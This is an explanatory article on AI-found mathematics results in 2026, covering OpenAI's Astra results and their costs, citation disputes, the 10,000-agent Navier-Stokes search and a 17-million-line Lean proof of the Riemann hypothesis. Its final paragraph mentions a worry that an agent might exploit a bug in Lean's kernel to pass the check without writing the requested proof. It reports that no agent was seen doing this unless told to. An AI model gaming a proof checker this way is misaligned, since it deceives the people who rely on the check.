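On 1 August OpenAI released ten results found by an early version of Astra, its next major model. They include new upper limits on how densely balls can fill a high-dimensional space, a group that is not sofic (simpler groups cannot approximate it in a certain way), a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, and a proof of Ehrhart's conjecture about the volume of convex bodies. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI's paper on the results, states that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total at the rates for Sol, a model OpenAI was already selling.

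The word "total" implies $200 per result. Willison (2026), in a blog post that borrows OpenAI's title, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, instead took the figure to be just under $2,000 per problem, or about $20,000 altogether.

On either reading, the figure covers only the search. OpenAI gave no price for the work that followed, in which staff wrote the manuscripts with the model's help and the model translated each argument into Lean. Quartz (2026) describes a 249-page manuscript and Lean files that contain no "sorry", the keyword that marks a missing step in a formal proof.

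A more serious omission is the number of failures. Willison pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it spent the same amount on without finding a solution. OpenAI's Noam Brown confirmed that there were some. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes him as saying that the team had tried other major problems without success and had not spent much on each. He gave no number. If every attempt cost $200, the cost per success depends on the missing number as follows:

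| Problems tried | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | $200 |
| 50 | 20% | $1,000 |
| 200 | 5% | $4,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | $20,000 |

The August announcement doesn't rule out any of the lower rows. Google DeepMind disclosed more in May, when it reported that an agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems at "a few hundred dollars" per problem. If each problem cost $300, each solution cost about $11,800, since the agent solved only one problem in 39.

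### Solving the same problems with another model

Levent Alpöge, who had found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture with Anthropic's Fable, gave the same model the ten problems, and it solved five within a day. He used a generic prompt, let the model work without help and cut off its internet access so it could not look up OpenAI's proofs. The two models found essentially the same argument only for Ehrhart's conjecture.

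This replication suggests that neither model was reproducing a proof from its training data, since two models reproducing the same source would have agreed more often. It also suggests that several of these problems have more than one proof that a model can find, which raises the chance that any single attempt succeeds. The test included only problems that Alpöge already knew a model could solve, so it cannot show that Astra was no great advance on existing models, although some commentators took it that way.

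Knowing which problems are solvable is worth a lot of money. If a model solves one open problem in 20, a list of the problems it can solve saves 95% of the attempts. Thezvi similarly says that other models can often solve a problem once Astra has shown where to look, but succeed less often on problems nobody has solved. The low cost of a replication is therefore weak evidence of what the original search cost.

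### Whose ideas were they?

Within days, specialists complained that OpenAI had taken credit for other people's work. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports two cases.

Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said the result on packing balls depends on an argument that he and a collaborator published in 2016, and that OpenAI presented the argument as its own in its paper. He called the practice systematic and thought it "points to research misconduct". The other case concerns the non-sofic group. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was stunned by the announcement until he read the proof as he would read a colleague's. He and others found that its key step combines ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. In his view, OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these papers in the manuscript,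 but the company had ignored them in its publicity. OpenAI had claimed in the announcement that none of the ten problems had seen progress on its main result for at least a decade.

OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians. It planned small updates to the paper, and it changed the wording of the announcement.

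The complaints affect how original the model's work seems, because when a paper leaves out a citation, readers credit the model with a step that somebody else took. Scientific American concludes that the model's strength is a superhuman patience for assembling puzzle pieces, without any profound intellectual leap. That may be right about the non-sofic group, but it is not obviously a criticism, because the pieces had been in print for seven years and the people who knew them best had not put them together. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

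Henry Yuen had a similar experience with the result closest to his own work, but he complained about the writing instead of the credit. The problem concerns games in which two players cannot communicate but may share entangled quantum particles. Suppose their best chance of winning one round is 90%. If they played 100 independent rounds, their chance of winning all of them would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. But if they receive all 100 questions at once, they can coordinate their answers across rounds, and it wasn't clear that their chance of winning every round would still fall exponentially as the number of rounds grows. Yuen proved in 2016 that it falls at least polynomially, which is a slower rate, and Astra proved that it falls exponentially.

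Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, describes a proof by OpenAI's model that starts where his own paper left off and overcomes the limits of his strategy with tricks probably known to specialists in neighbouring fields. A month earlier he had tried the problem on GPT-5.5, which made little progress. He expected that he could check the calculations in perhaps an afternoon, but that he would not learn from this why anyone would have thought of the approach. The manuscript covers routine preparation at length and introduces the crucial step without comment, much like the proofs that First Proof's referees read. In the model's narration of its thinking, which OpenAI published for each proof, Yuen found a "leap of intuition" exactly where he wanted an explanation. The Lean version did not help him understand the proof either.

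### 372 problems out of 4,000

On 6 October OpenAI published a much larger collection, produced by an unreleased internal model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) counts 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, while Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) gives 377 results, so the count depends a little on how one groups them. OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

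*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviewed the release four days later. The table combines its figures with those from the news reports. The numbers of full and partial solutions are approximate because they are calculated from rounded percentages.

| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | about 4,000 | |
| Problems with a listed result | 372 | 9.3% of those tried |
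| – solved completely | about 234 | 63% of the 372 |
| – solved in special cases | about 100 | 27% of the 372 |
| Manuscripts released | 722 | |
| – main result proved in Lean | 300 | 42% of the manuscripts |
| – repaired by 10 October | 14 | 1.9% of the manuscripts |
| – withdrawn by 10 October | 3 | 0.4% of the manuscripts |

Only 78 of the 372 results (21%) are counterexamples, and the rest prove general statements. Blumberg's point about concise counterexamples therefore applies to at most those 78.

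OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts within a day. The cause was a sign error, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). Leech and colleagues regard the 14 repairs as normal for research at this level. However, the total of 17 faulty manuscripts is a minimum, because it counts only those in which someone had noticed a fault within four days, and nobody had yet read most of the collection's proofs closely.

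The Lean proofs remove this worry for 300 manuscripts but leave the specification gap. As of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements match the problems as mathematicians understand them. There is little room for a mistake in the statement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the most famous result in the release, because it takes nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, Lean's shared library. A statement that needs pages of new definitions would have to be checked much more carefully.

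Some results also depend on others in the same release. One 62-page manuscript answers a version of Hilbert's tenth problem by showing that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its proof relies on two other new theorems from the release. If each of the three proofs independently had a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be 86%.

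### What each success cost

Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI states in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took as much computing as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues convert this to about 1 to 20 million tokens and, "very very roughly", $100 to $1,000.

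If each of the 4,000 problems cost this much, OpenAI spent between $400,000 and $4 million. That is about $1,100 to $10,800 per listed result (372 in total), or $1,700 to $17,100 per complete solution (234 in total). The cost per success is therefore 11 to 17 times the cost per attempt.

The calculation assumes that failures cost as much as successes. OpenAI's average covers only the problems with results, and failures could well have used more computing, because a model that finds a proof can stop early. Nvidia's system at the 2026 Olympiad used about 2.5 times as many tokens on a problem it failed to solve as on one it solved. At that ratio, each listed result would cost between $2,500 and $25,400. If the model gave up early and used half as much computing on a failure as on a success, the cost would be $590 to $5,900.

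The number of attempts per problem also matters. "A single prompt to a single agent" describes the size of one run, but not how many runs each problem received. If OpenAI ran the same prompt five times and published the best answer, all of these figures should be five times higher.

The average also does not cover the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues cite a note in OpenAI's repository saying that this result did not come from the standard procedure. They infer that it needed far more than three hours.

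The ordinary results took an estimated 1 to 20 million tokens each, which is 25 to 500 times the length of a 50-page paper (about 40,000 tokens). A model can work out perhaps a few thousand ideas in that many tokens, at a page each, and much of the total must go to the details of the idea that works. That leaves no room for exhaustive search and little for trying one standard technique after another. "Brute force" better describes the choice of problems, since OpenAI tried thousands and more than 90% of the attempts produced nothing it listed. Tao described this approach in January, when the success rate on the Erdős problems was 1–2%, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's attempts.

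The rate also depends on which problems are on the list. Leech and colleagues compare the rate with the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement and still think it "insanely impressive", because they regard the 4,000 as major open problems. They say the apparent proofs cover 90 problems from a list of 500 leading open problems compiled by AI models.

### New ideas or new combinations

Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes a prediction that mathematicians would need months to decide whether the proofs contain important new ideas or mostly recombine existing techniques. Early assessments differ by result.

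The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the clearest case of a combination. The zeros that matter for the primes lie in a vertical strip of width one, centred on the critical line. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a sliver at each edge that narrows with height. The 199-page proof excludes them from an eighth of the strip on each side, so the number of primes below x differs from the predicted value by at most about x^(7/8). For x = 10¹⁶, the error is up to about 10¹⁴, while the full hypothesis gives about 10⁸.

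Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, whose techniques the proof uses in part, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Mathematicians had long expected such a result to need new concepts. The number theorist Frank Calegari, quoted by Leech and colleagues, described it as an intermediate result that no one had imagined proving without also proving the full hypothesis. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford called it the most significant achievement of AI in mathematics so far. These opinions are compatible, because the proof may contain little that is new and still be hard to find. Known ideas can be combined in an enormous number of ways, almost none of which work. Anthropic's proof of the full hypothesis superseded the result in November.

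The school method for multiplying two n × n matrices (tables of numbers) takes about n³ steps. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent below 3 in the late 1960s, and decades of work had brought it down to about 2.37. The October release lowers it to 9/4, or 2.25. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the model's method is completely different from the one behind the earlier records.

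On 23 November, OpenAI added to the collection a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question. Anthropic had published a proof with a somewhat stronger bound the same day (Aaronson 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). OpenAI next added a proof that no method of multiplying matrices can beat the exponent 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues had often been extremely confident that the true exponent was 2, and that he had never expected a proof of any limit above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP. As with the unit-distance problem, a model that merely repeated the prevailing opinion would have looked for the wrong answer.

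The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture seems to contain the strangest new idea. A unique game consists of variables that each take one of k values, and constraints on pairs of variables. Each constraint matches every value of one variable with exactly one value of the other. If some assignment satisfies all the constraints, you can easily find it by guessing the value of one variable, following the constraints to the others, and trying the next value if you reach a contradiction.

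Subhash Khot conjectured that even a slight imperfection makes the task extremely hard. Specifically, he conjectured that for any small positive number ε, there is a k for which it is NP-hard to distinguish games where some assignment satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints from games where no assignment satisfies more than a fraction ε. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. If the conjecture is true, then for many optimisation problems it is NP-hard to get even slightly closer to the best solution than a standard method does.

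On 11 September, Dor Minzer, an MIT expert on the Unique Games Conjecture, heard rumours of an AI proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). Friends advised him to publish any results he had quickly, and three researchers rushed to release a milestone result before OpenAI could release its proof.

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, read OpenAI's paper on the evening of its release and sent her reactions to Aaronson, her husband. Proofs in this area usually encode each value as a long string, chosen so that a test can detect errors by reading only a few positions. Researchers had relied on a small number of such codes. Moshkovitz wrote that the new proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", built by a recursive construction unlike that of either standard code, the long code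 or the short code. The collection also contains proofs of the conjecture's main applications that do not rely on the conjecture.

She thought much less of the writing. The paper cites earlier work without explaining why that work applies despite known impossibility results, and many of the citations are irrelevant. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help. When she asked Astra to state what one central component does, it had to combine claims from all over the paper. The proof has a Lean certificate, which means a computer has checked it, but as far as Aaronson could tell the next day, no human yet understood it. Moshkovitz still suspects there is a more natural proof that uses a code based on half-spaces, and she expects to learn a lot from the model's proof.

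## 10,000 agents on the Navier-Stokes problem

Most of OpenAI's October results came from one agent working for about three hours. A month earlier, the company had used about 10,000 agents to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. This was the most expensive mathematical search whose size has been published.

### Blowup with and without a force

The Navier-Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to every point of a fluid. They treat the fluid as continuous, so you can look at ever smaller amounts of it without reaching a molecule. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that solutions exist in a generalised sense, but nobody knew whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. The alternative is blowup, in which the speed somewhere in the fluid grows without limit in a finite time. Viscosity, the fluid's internal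 friction, works against blowup by evening out differences in speed. The Euler equations describe a fluid without viscosity.

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The official description, by Charles Fefferman of Princeton, lists four statements, and proving any one of them solves the problem. In statements A and B, a smooth flow stays smooth if no outside force acts on it. In C and D, some smooth starting flow and some smooth force lead to a breakdown. A and C are set in unlimited space, and B and D in a space that repeats periodically.

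A force makes blowup much easier to construct. You can write down any flow, including one whose speed becomes infinite, put it into the equations and define the force as the remainder. The equations then hold automatically. As OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* explains, the difficulty is choosing a flow that blows up while the remainder stays smooth. Without a force, the remainder must be zero.

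OpenAI's agents proved C and D, which settles the prize problem as Fefferman stated it. But their proof left A open, since a fluid with no external force might still always flow smoothly. According to *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026), many mathematicians therefore regard the version without a force as the real problem.

The answer was the one experts expected, unlike in the unit-distance problem. Diego Córdoba, a mathematician in Madrid, recalls in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* that ten years ago nobody believed in a Navier–Stokes singularity. Opinion began to change in 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo found strong evidence of blowup for the Euler equations inside a cylinder. By 7 September 2026, the day before OpenAI's announcement, mathematicians widely expected blowup both with and without a smooth force,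 according to Tao (2026) in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*.

### Where people steered the search

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the run in enough detail to separate what people decided from what the agents did.

| Stage | What people decided | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Start, 1 September | After hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had fallen, they chose to try all the open ones and a few others | Worked in groups whose members could exchange messages |
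| Versions | They gave A and B to some groups, and C and D to others | Tried to prove the version they received |
| Easier problems | They added related questions, including blowup for the Euler equations | Nearly 100 agents proved Euler blowup without a force in about 50 hours |
| Concentration | They moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof | Continued from that proof, with about 10,000 agents in the group that succeeded |
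| New model | They switched the agents to a version of the model with more training | Continued with the new version |
| Merging | They encouraged varied approaches, then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's best insights for new prompts | The successful group worked from such prompts |
| Proof, 5 September | | Finished about 88 hours after the first agents started |
| Lean | They had GPT-6 Astra formalise the proof | Astra took another 17 hours |

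People therefore chose the problem, divided up its versions, and decided when to abandon the alternatives. OpenAI says the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results, and it mentions no mathematical step that a person supplied. People decided fairly late to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. The Euler proof cannot have been ready before hour 50, so the agents needed at most 38 hours after receiving it.

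The search was not language-only, because the agents could run code and read a stored copy of the web.

Five days before the announcement, Tao (2026) used the Navier-Stokes problem as an example when he warned of a mainly AI-generated solution that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". According to eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), his scenario included a company running the whole search in private with enormous computing power. OpenAI disclosed the main decisions and the totals, but not what each group tried or which insights the merged prompts contained. Anthropic's logs of the zeta search show much more about where the idea came from, though that run used about one four-thousandth as many tokens.

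### A vortex that shrinks to a point

The proof constructs a vortex whose core contracts to a point. Fluid spirals in towards the axis and flows out along it, both up and down. The fluid spins faster as it moves inward, although viscosity carries some of the spin back out.

Let τ be the time left before the blowup. The core's radius shrinks like τ^(1/2) and its height like τ^(1/2 − h), where h is a fixed positive number below 0.01. The core therefore becomes ever more slender, and its volume shrinks like τ^(3/2 − h). The speeds around and along the axis grow like τ^(−1/2 − h). Kinetic energy is proportional to volume times speed squared, so the core's energy behaves like

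τ^(3/2 − h) × τ^(−1 − 2h) = τ^(1/2 − 3h).

The exponent is positive, so the energy in the core falls to zero even as the speed becomes infinite. Whenever the time left falls by a factor of 100, the speed rises roughly tenfold and the energy falls roughly tenfold.

The hard part of the proof concerns the region just outside the core, where the vortex has to join a calmer outer flow. The momentum there does not balance, and the force needed to sustain the flow would become infinite. To fix this, the agents added pulses, which are rings of small, rapid ripples. A pulse has zero average velocity around its ring, but it still carries momentum. Fluid moving outward spins slightly faster than its surroundings and fluid moving inward spins slightly slower, so both movements transfer spin outward. The proof adjusts the pulses so that this transfer supplies the missing momentum, which leaves only a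 smooth external force.

Each pulse first grows by taking energy from differences in the speed of the fluid around it. The same differences squeeze its ripples closer together until viscosity damps them, so the pulse dies out by itself.

*Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026) explains a further constraint. If you multiply a pulse's amplitude by *a*, you multiply the momentum it carries by *a*². Since *a*² is never negative, making a pulse stronger or reversing its sign cannot reverse the direction of the transfer. The proof therefore uses two families of pulses with different directions, and shapes the vortex so that the missing momentum always lies between those directions. Repeated corrections then remove the errors the pulses leave behind.

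Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had meanwhile proved blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They extended a method that Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. The method adds ever finer layers of oscillations, and the existing flow amplifies each new layer until that layer dominates just before the blowup. Tao (2026) notes that the fine layers barely affect the coarse ones. In OpenAI's proof that effect is essential, because without the pulses the vortex would need an infinite force.

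The two proofs share the idea of using a flow to amplify small oscillations. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whom Fefferman calls the heroes of the story. OpenAI's paper does not mention them in its survey of earlier work.

Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI took up his and Alpöge's direction after hearing of their progress, and has asked whether the private drafts they had put into Codex played a part. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the work before it was public. It acknowledges that the pair were first to the forced Euler result, and says that its proofs differ significantly from theirs. But Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company told reporters it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped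 improve its models.

### What 130 billion tokens cost

The agents generated about 130 billion output tokens and sent 2.7 million messages, or about 48,000 tokens per message. Most of these tokens must be reasoning and code that the agents wrote between messages, since that many would fill about 60 pages and few messages would be that long.

The run used 10,000 agents over 88 hours, or at most 880,000 agent-hours. If the full group existed only after the Euler proof, the total was at most 380,000. The agents used an average of 13 million tokens each. Leech and colleagues estimated 1 to 20 million tokens for a typical October result, so the Navier–Stokes search used about as many tokens as 10,000 of those searches combined.

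OpenAI has not published the cost of running the internal model. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, a blog post about the announcement, Willison (2026) applied the public price of GPT-6 Astra to all 300 billion output tokens that OpenAI had used across every problem it tried. He got $15 million, which implies $50 per million tokens. At that price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million.

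Other estimates come from NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) and from the headline of Latent Space's *OpenAI reports Navier-Stokes singularity find in 88 hours using Astra-next*. The last column of the table gives each estimate divided by the number of output tokens it covers.

| Source | Estimate | What it covers | Implied price per million output tokens |
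|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI executives, in Axios | "millions of dollars" | Navier–Stokes | |
| Calculation above | $6.5 million | Navier–Stokes | $50 |
| NPR | $6–10 million | Navier–Stokes | $46–77 |
| Willison | $15 million | All problems | $50 |
| NPR | $15–20 million | All problems | $50–67 |
| Latent Space | over $40 million | Navier–Stokes | over $308 |

The $6.5 million and $15 million figures are consistent because they apply the same price to different numbers of tokens. The $40 million figure requires a price six times as high, which the headline doesn't explain. Input tokens could explain part of the gap, since companies also charge for the text a model reads, and agents in a large group read a lot of each other's work. But at Astra's output price, input tokens and other costs would have to add more than $33 million. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine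 that the computing cost several million dollars, which fits the $6.5 million figure much better.

Still, $6.5 million is only a rough estimate. It leaves out reading, running code and the Lean translation. A public price also includes a profit margin, while the internal model may need more computing per token than Astra.

A fair cost per success must include the attempts on the other problems, which used about 170 billion tokens, or $8.5 million. OpenAI announced no solution to any other Millennium problem from this run. Dividing the full $15 million between the two announced solutions gives $7.5 million each, but the Euler proof cost far less. It took about 100 × 50 = 5,000 agent-hours. If those agents wrote at the same average speed as the Navier–Stokes agents, they produced between 0.7 and 1.7 billion tokens, at a cost of about $37,000 to $86,000.

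### Breadth, depth or a stronger model

Some of the money was wasted on groups trying to prove statement A, which a later proof showed to be false. Even in the successful group, agents exchanged messages and received prompts built from earlier results, so the 10,000 agents can't be counted as 10,000 independent attempts.

Depth probably mattered more. The proof fills 166 pages, and its parts depend on each other, because the vortex has to produce exactly the kind of imbalance that pulses can repair. At 800 tokens a page, the paper is about 130,000 tokens long, so the search generated about a million times as much text as the paper contains. A million independent drafts would have been a much worse use of those tokens, because agents that build on earlier work, as in Huang and Yang's loop, don't have to rediscover it. A critic can still reasonably call the search brute force for its volume.

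The Euler proof is the best evidence that the model mattered. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked for almost a year, mainly with Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol, before their breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI's newer model settled the version without a force in about two days, with 100 agents and probably for less than $100,000. The comparison is uneven because the teams proved different statements by different methods, and the pair also worked on other equations during that year. For Navier–Stokes itself, we can't separate the effect of the model from that of the number of agents, because OpenAI changed the model during the run. Researchers could test this by giving the same problem to 100 agents with the new model and to 10,000 with the old one.

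The state of the field also helped. An anonymous reader of Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) argues that agents could simply follow a promising path people had already found, whereas P versus NP has no path to explore. The failures in the same run support this, since 170 billion tokens produced no announced solution to the other Millennium problems. But the argument is weaker than it looked in September, because within a month OpenAI's model proved the Unique Games Conjecture using a kind of code that specialists had not considered.

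The rumour itself may have been valuable. Willison compares the episode to computer security, where hearing that a bug exists can be enough to lead someone to it. The rumour was about the wrong result, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved Navier–Stokes, but it still led OpenAI to spend the money.

### Reading the 166 pages

Astra's formalisation took 17 hours. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that the same work would have taken people 132,800 hours. A computer has checked the resulting proof of the theorem, but this does not certify every sentence of the paper. Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argues that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. This problem is separate from the specification gap, which concerns the statement of a theorem. If Hansen is right, the theorem still stands, but a reader who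 doubts a step on page 90 of the paper cannot rely on Lean to settle it.

Mathematicians found the paper very hard to read. Two weeks after the announcement, Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the paper did not explain which parts were important and which were routine. He expected it could help the field after "some serious re-writing".

Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University began to provide this the same month. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026) reconstructs the vortex, and the second part, from November, covers the pulses. They claim no original mathematical contribution, but they simplify some steps and add a new linear model that explains the inner core. Their more readable version of the proof runs to more than 280 pages across the two papers, considerably longer than the original.

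Other mathematicians could use the theorem without waiting for a readable proof. In *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, Cao, Chi and Nie (2026) start with any smooth flow, bring the fluid to rest in a small region, and insert a shrunken copy of OpenAI's solution there. The two flows do not touch, so they cannot interfere. An arbitrarily small change to the force, by some measures of size, can therefore make a smooth flow blow up.

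### The proofs without a force

*Finite-Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* could treat any smooth error left by its construction as an outside force, but the Euler proof from the same week had no force to absorb such errors. *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026), which concerns a related equation, summarises the Euler proof's method. Each stage starts with an exact solution of the Euler equations and adds localised oscillations and corrections to obtain another exact solution. The changes to the starting flow are small enough to add up to something smooth, while the velocity gradients that develop later become arbitrarily steep.

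On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a 79-page proof of blowup for the unforced Navier–Stokes equations, written with heavy use of AI. With Matei Coiculescu, they also released a proof for the unforced Euler equations. Both proofs have Lean versions. The Navier–Stokes result refutes statement A, which OpenAI's September proof had left open.

In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) describes the strategy for Navier–Stokes as one of the expected paths. A computer first finds an approximate solution that is discretely self-similar, meaning the same pattern recurs at ever smaller scales as the blowup approaches. Rigorous estimates then show that an exact solution lies close to it.

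An approximate solution can help prove that an exact one exists nearby. For example, 1.414 is an approximate solution of the much simpler equation x² = 2. At x = 1.414, x² − 2 is about −0.0006, and its slope is at least 2.8 for larger x, so it must reach zero before x has increased by 0.0003. For a fluid, the proof starts from an approximate flow and needs bounds on how far that flow is from satisfying the equations and on how strongly the equations respond to small changes in the flow.

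Researchers had been searching for a good enough approximation for years, using simulations and neural networks. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) pointed to a promising candidate for the Euler equations from Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar. They had found it with a neural network, using language models mainly for secondary tasks, but had not yet rigorously proved that it was stable.

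Experts can relate the November proof to earlier work more easily than the September one, because it follows this route and they knew the plan before they saw the details. Tao considers the Euler paper human-readable, but he calls the Navier–Stokes paper only "technically human-readable" and thinks it needs more work to be a properly written proof.

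## A proof of 17 million lines and a proof of five pages

On 20 November, the same day as the Navier–Stokes proof without a force, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. Twelve days later, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. Computers have checked both proofs, so we can be about equally sure of both theorems. But nobody has read the Riemann hypothesis proof, whereas one mathematician explained the five-page proof to others within days.

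### The Riemann hypothesis as computer code

Under the hypothesis, all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on the critical line, where the real part is ½. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that this gives the best possible bound on how far the count of primes strays from its expected value. Alpöge's proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in regular sequences, such as the primes ending in 7.

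Hardly anyone doubted the hypothesis. Computers had already verified it for the first 12 trillion relevant zeros, according to Pagel's *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026). This was brute force in the strict sense, and it could never have produced a proof, because there are infinitely many zeros. Few people expected a proof soon. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) cites Tao's prediction that a team of humans and AI might find one by 2050.

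Alpöge's four-page announcement sketches the idea, gives a rough timeline and links to the Lean archive, which has 175,187 files. A prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and its Theorem 1 began with the statement that a real number other than ½ is either greater or less than ½. Alpöge thought it would be wrong to publish this version, so he released only the Lean files. He had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around the argument, and he plans to write a proper account once he can simplify it.

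### The idea, and who contributed it

Naskręcki's *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three steps:

1. Number theory gives an upper limit on a certain sum over the primes up to x. The limit is x^(1/2 + 9ε), where ε can be as small as you like. It holds for every x in a series of windows, each of which runs from some large number Y to Y^(3/2).
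2. Analysis turns this limit into a fact about zeros. A zero with real part β adds a wave of height roughly x^β to the sum. If β were 0.6, the wave would eventually rise above the limit. After some work to show that other waves cannot hide this one, it follows that no zero has a real part greater than ½.
3. The zeros are symmetric about the critical line, so a zero with real part 0.4 would have a partner at 0.6. Step 2 has excluded the partner, which leaves only the line itself.

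Steps 2 and 3 use well-understood methods. Step 1 is the difficult one, and it descends from Sergei Stepanov's proof of an analogue of the hypothesis with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method shows that an equation has few solutions by constructing a polynomial that is zero many times over at each of them. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counted with multiplicity, so if it has a tenfold zero at every solution, there are at most 100 solutions.

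You test for a tenfold zero by differentiating the polynomial repeatedly. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so the method has no obvious counterpart for them. Claude and Alpöge replaced multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another with a different group of symmetries. Each lift imitates one unit of multiplicity. For a sum over primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, or 100 million when X is 10¹⁶.

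Alpöge singled out this suggestion, saying it would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". It looks like a guiding idea because it determines the form of the whole estimate and seems hard to reach by trying standard techniques in turn. The evidence for how it arose is weaker than for the August result on the zeta function, for which Anthropic released the logs. Here we depend on Alpöge's recollections and a timeline that Claude compiled.

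*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge on how he and Claude divided the work. He says he planned to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and guided Claude to the right analogous situation, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The timeline runs 41 days, from OpenAI's release on 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge had recognised one of the less prominent arguments in that release as Stepanov's method without the multiplicity.

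Alpöge supplied much more mathematics than Jarred Sumner, whose messages during the August search were mostly encouragement. Alpöge had planned since his student days to work on the hypothesis and had tried to learn every tool that might help. We don't know whether Claude would have found the proof alone or with a less prepared partner.

### What a Lean check guarantees

The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the proof checker and its main library, confirmed the proof within a day. Their statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), uses four tests that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had set out nine days earlier in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena.

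| Question | Answer for the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean? | Yes. It is the statement in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Yes. Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Yes. Two independent programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement and found a match |
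| Is the proof valid? | Yes. Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it |

The kernel is the small part of Lean that checks every step. Mistakes elsewhere in the system can't let a false theorem through, but a bug in the kernel might. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in discoveries of such bugs in 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the requested proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless told to.

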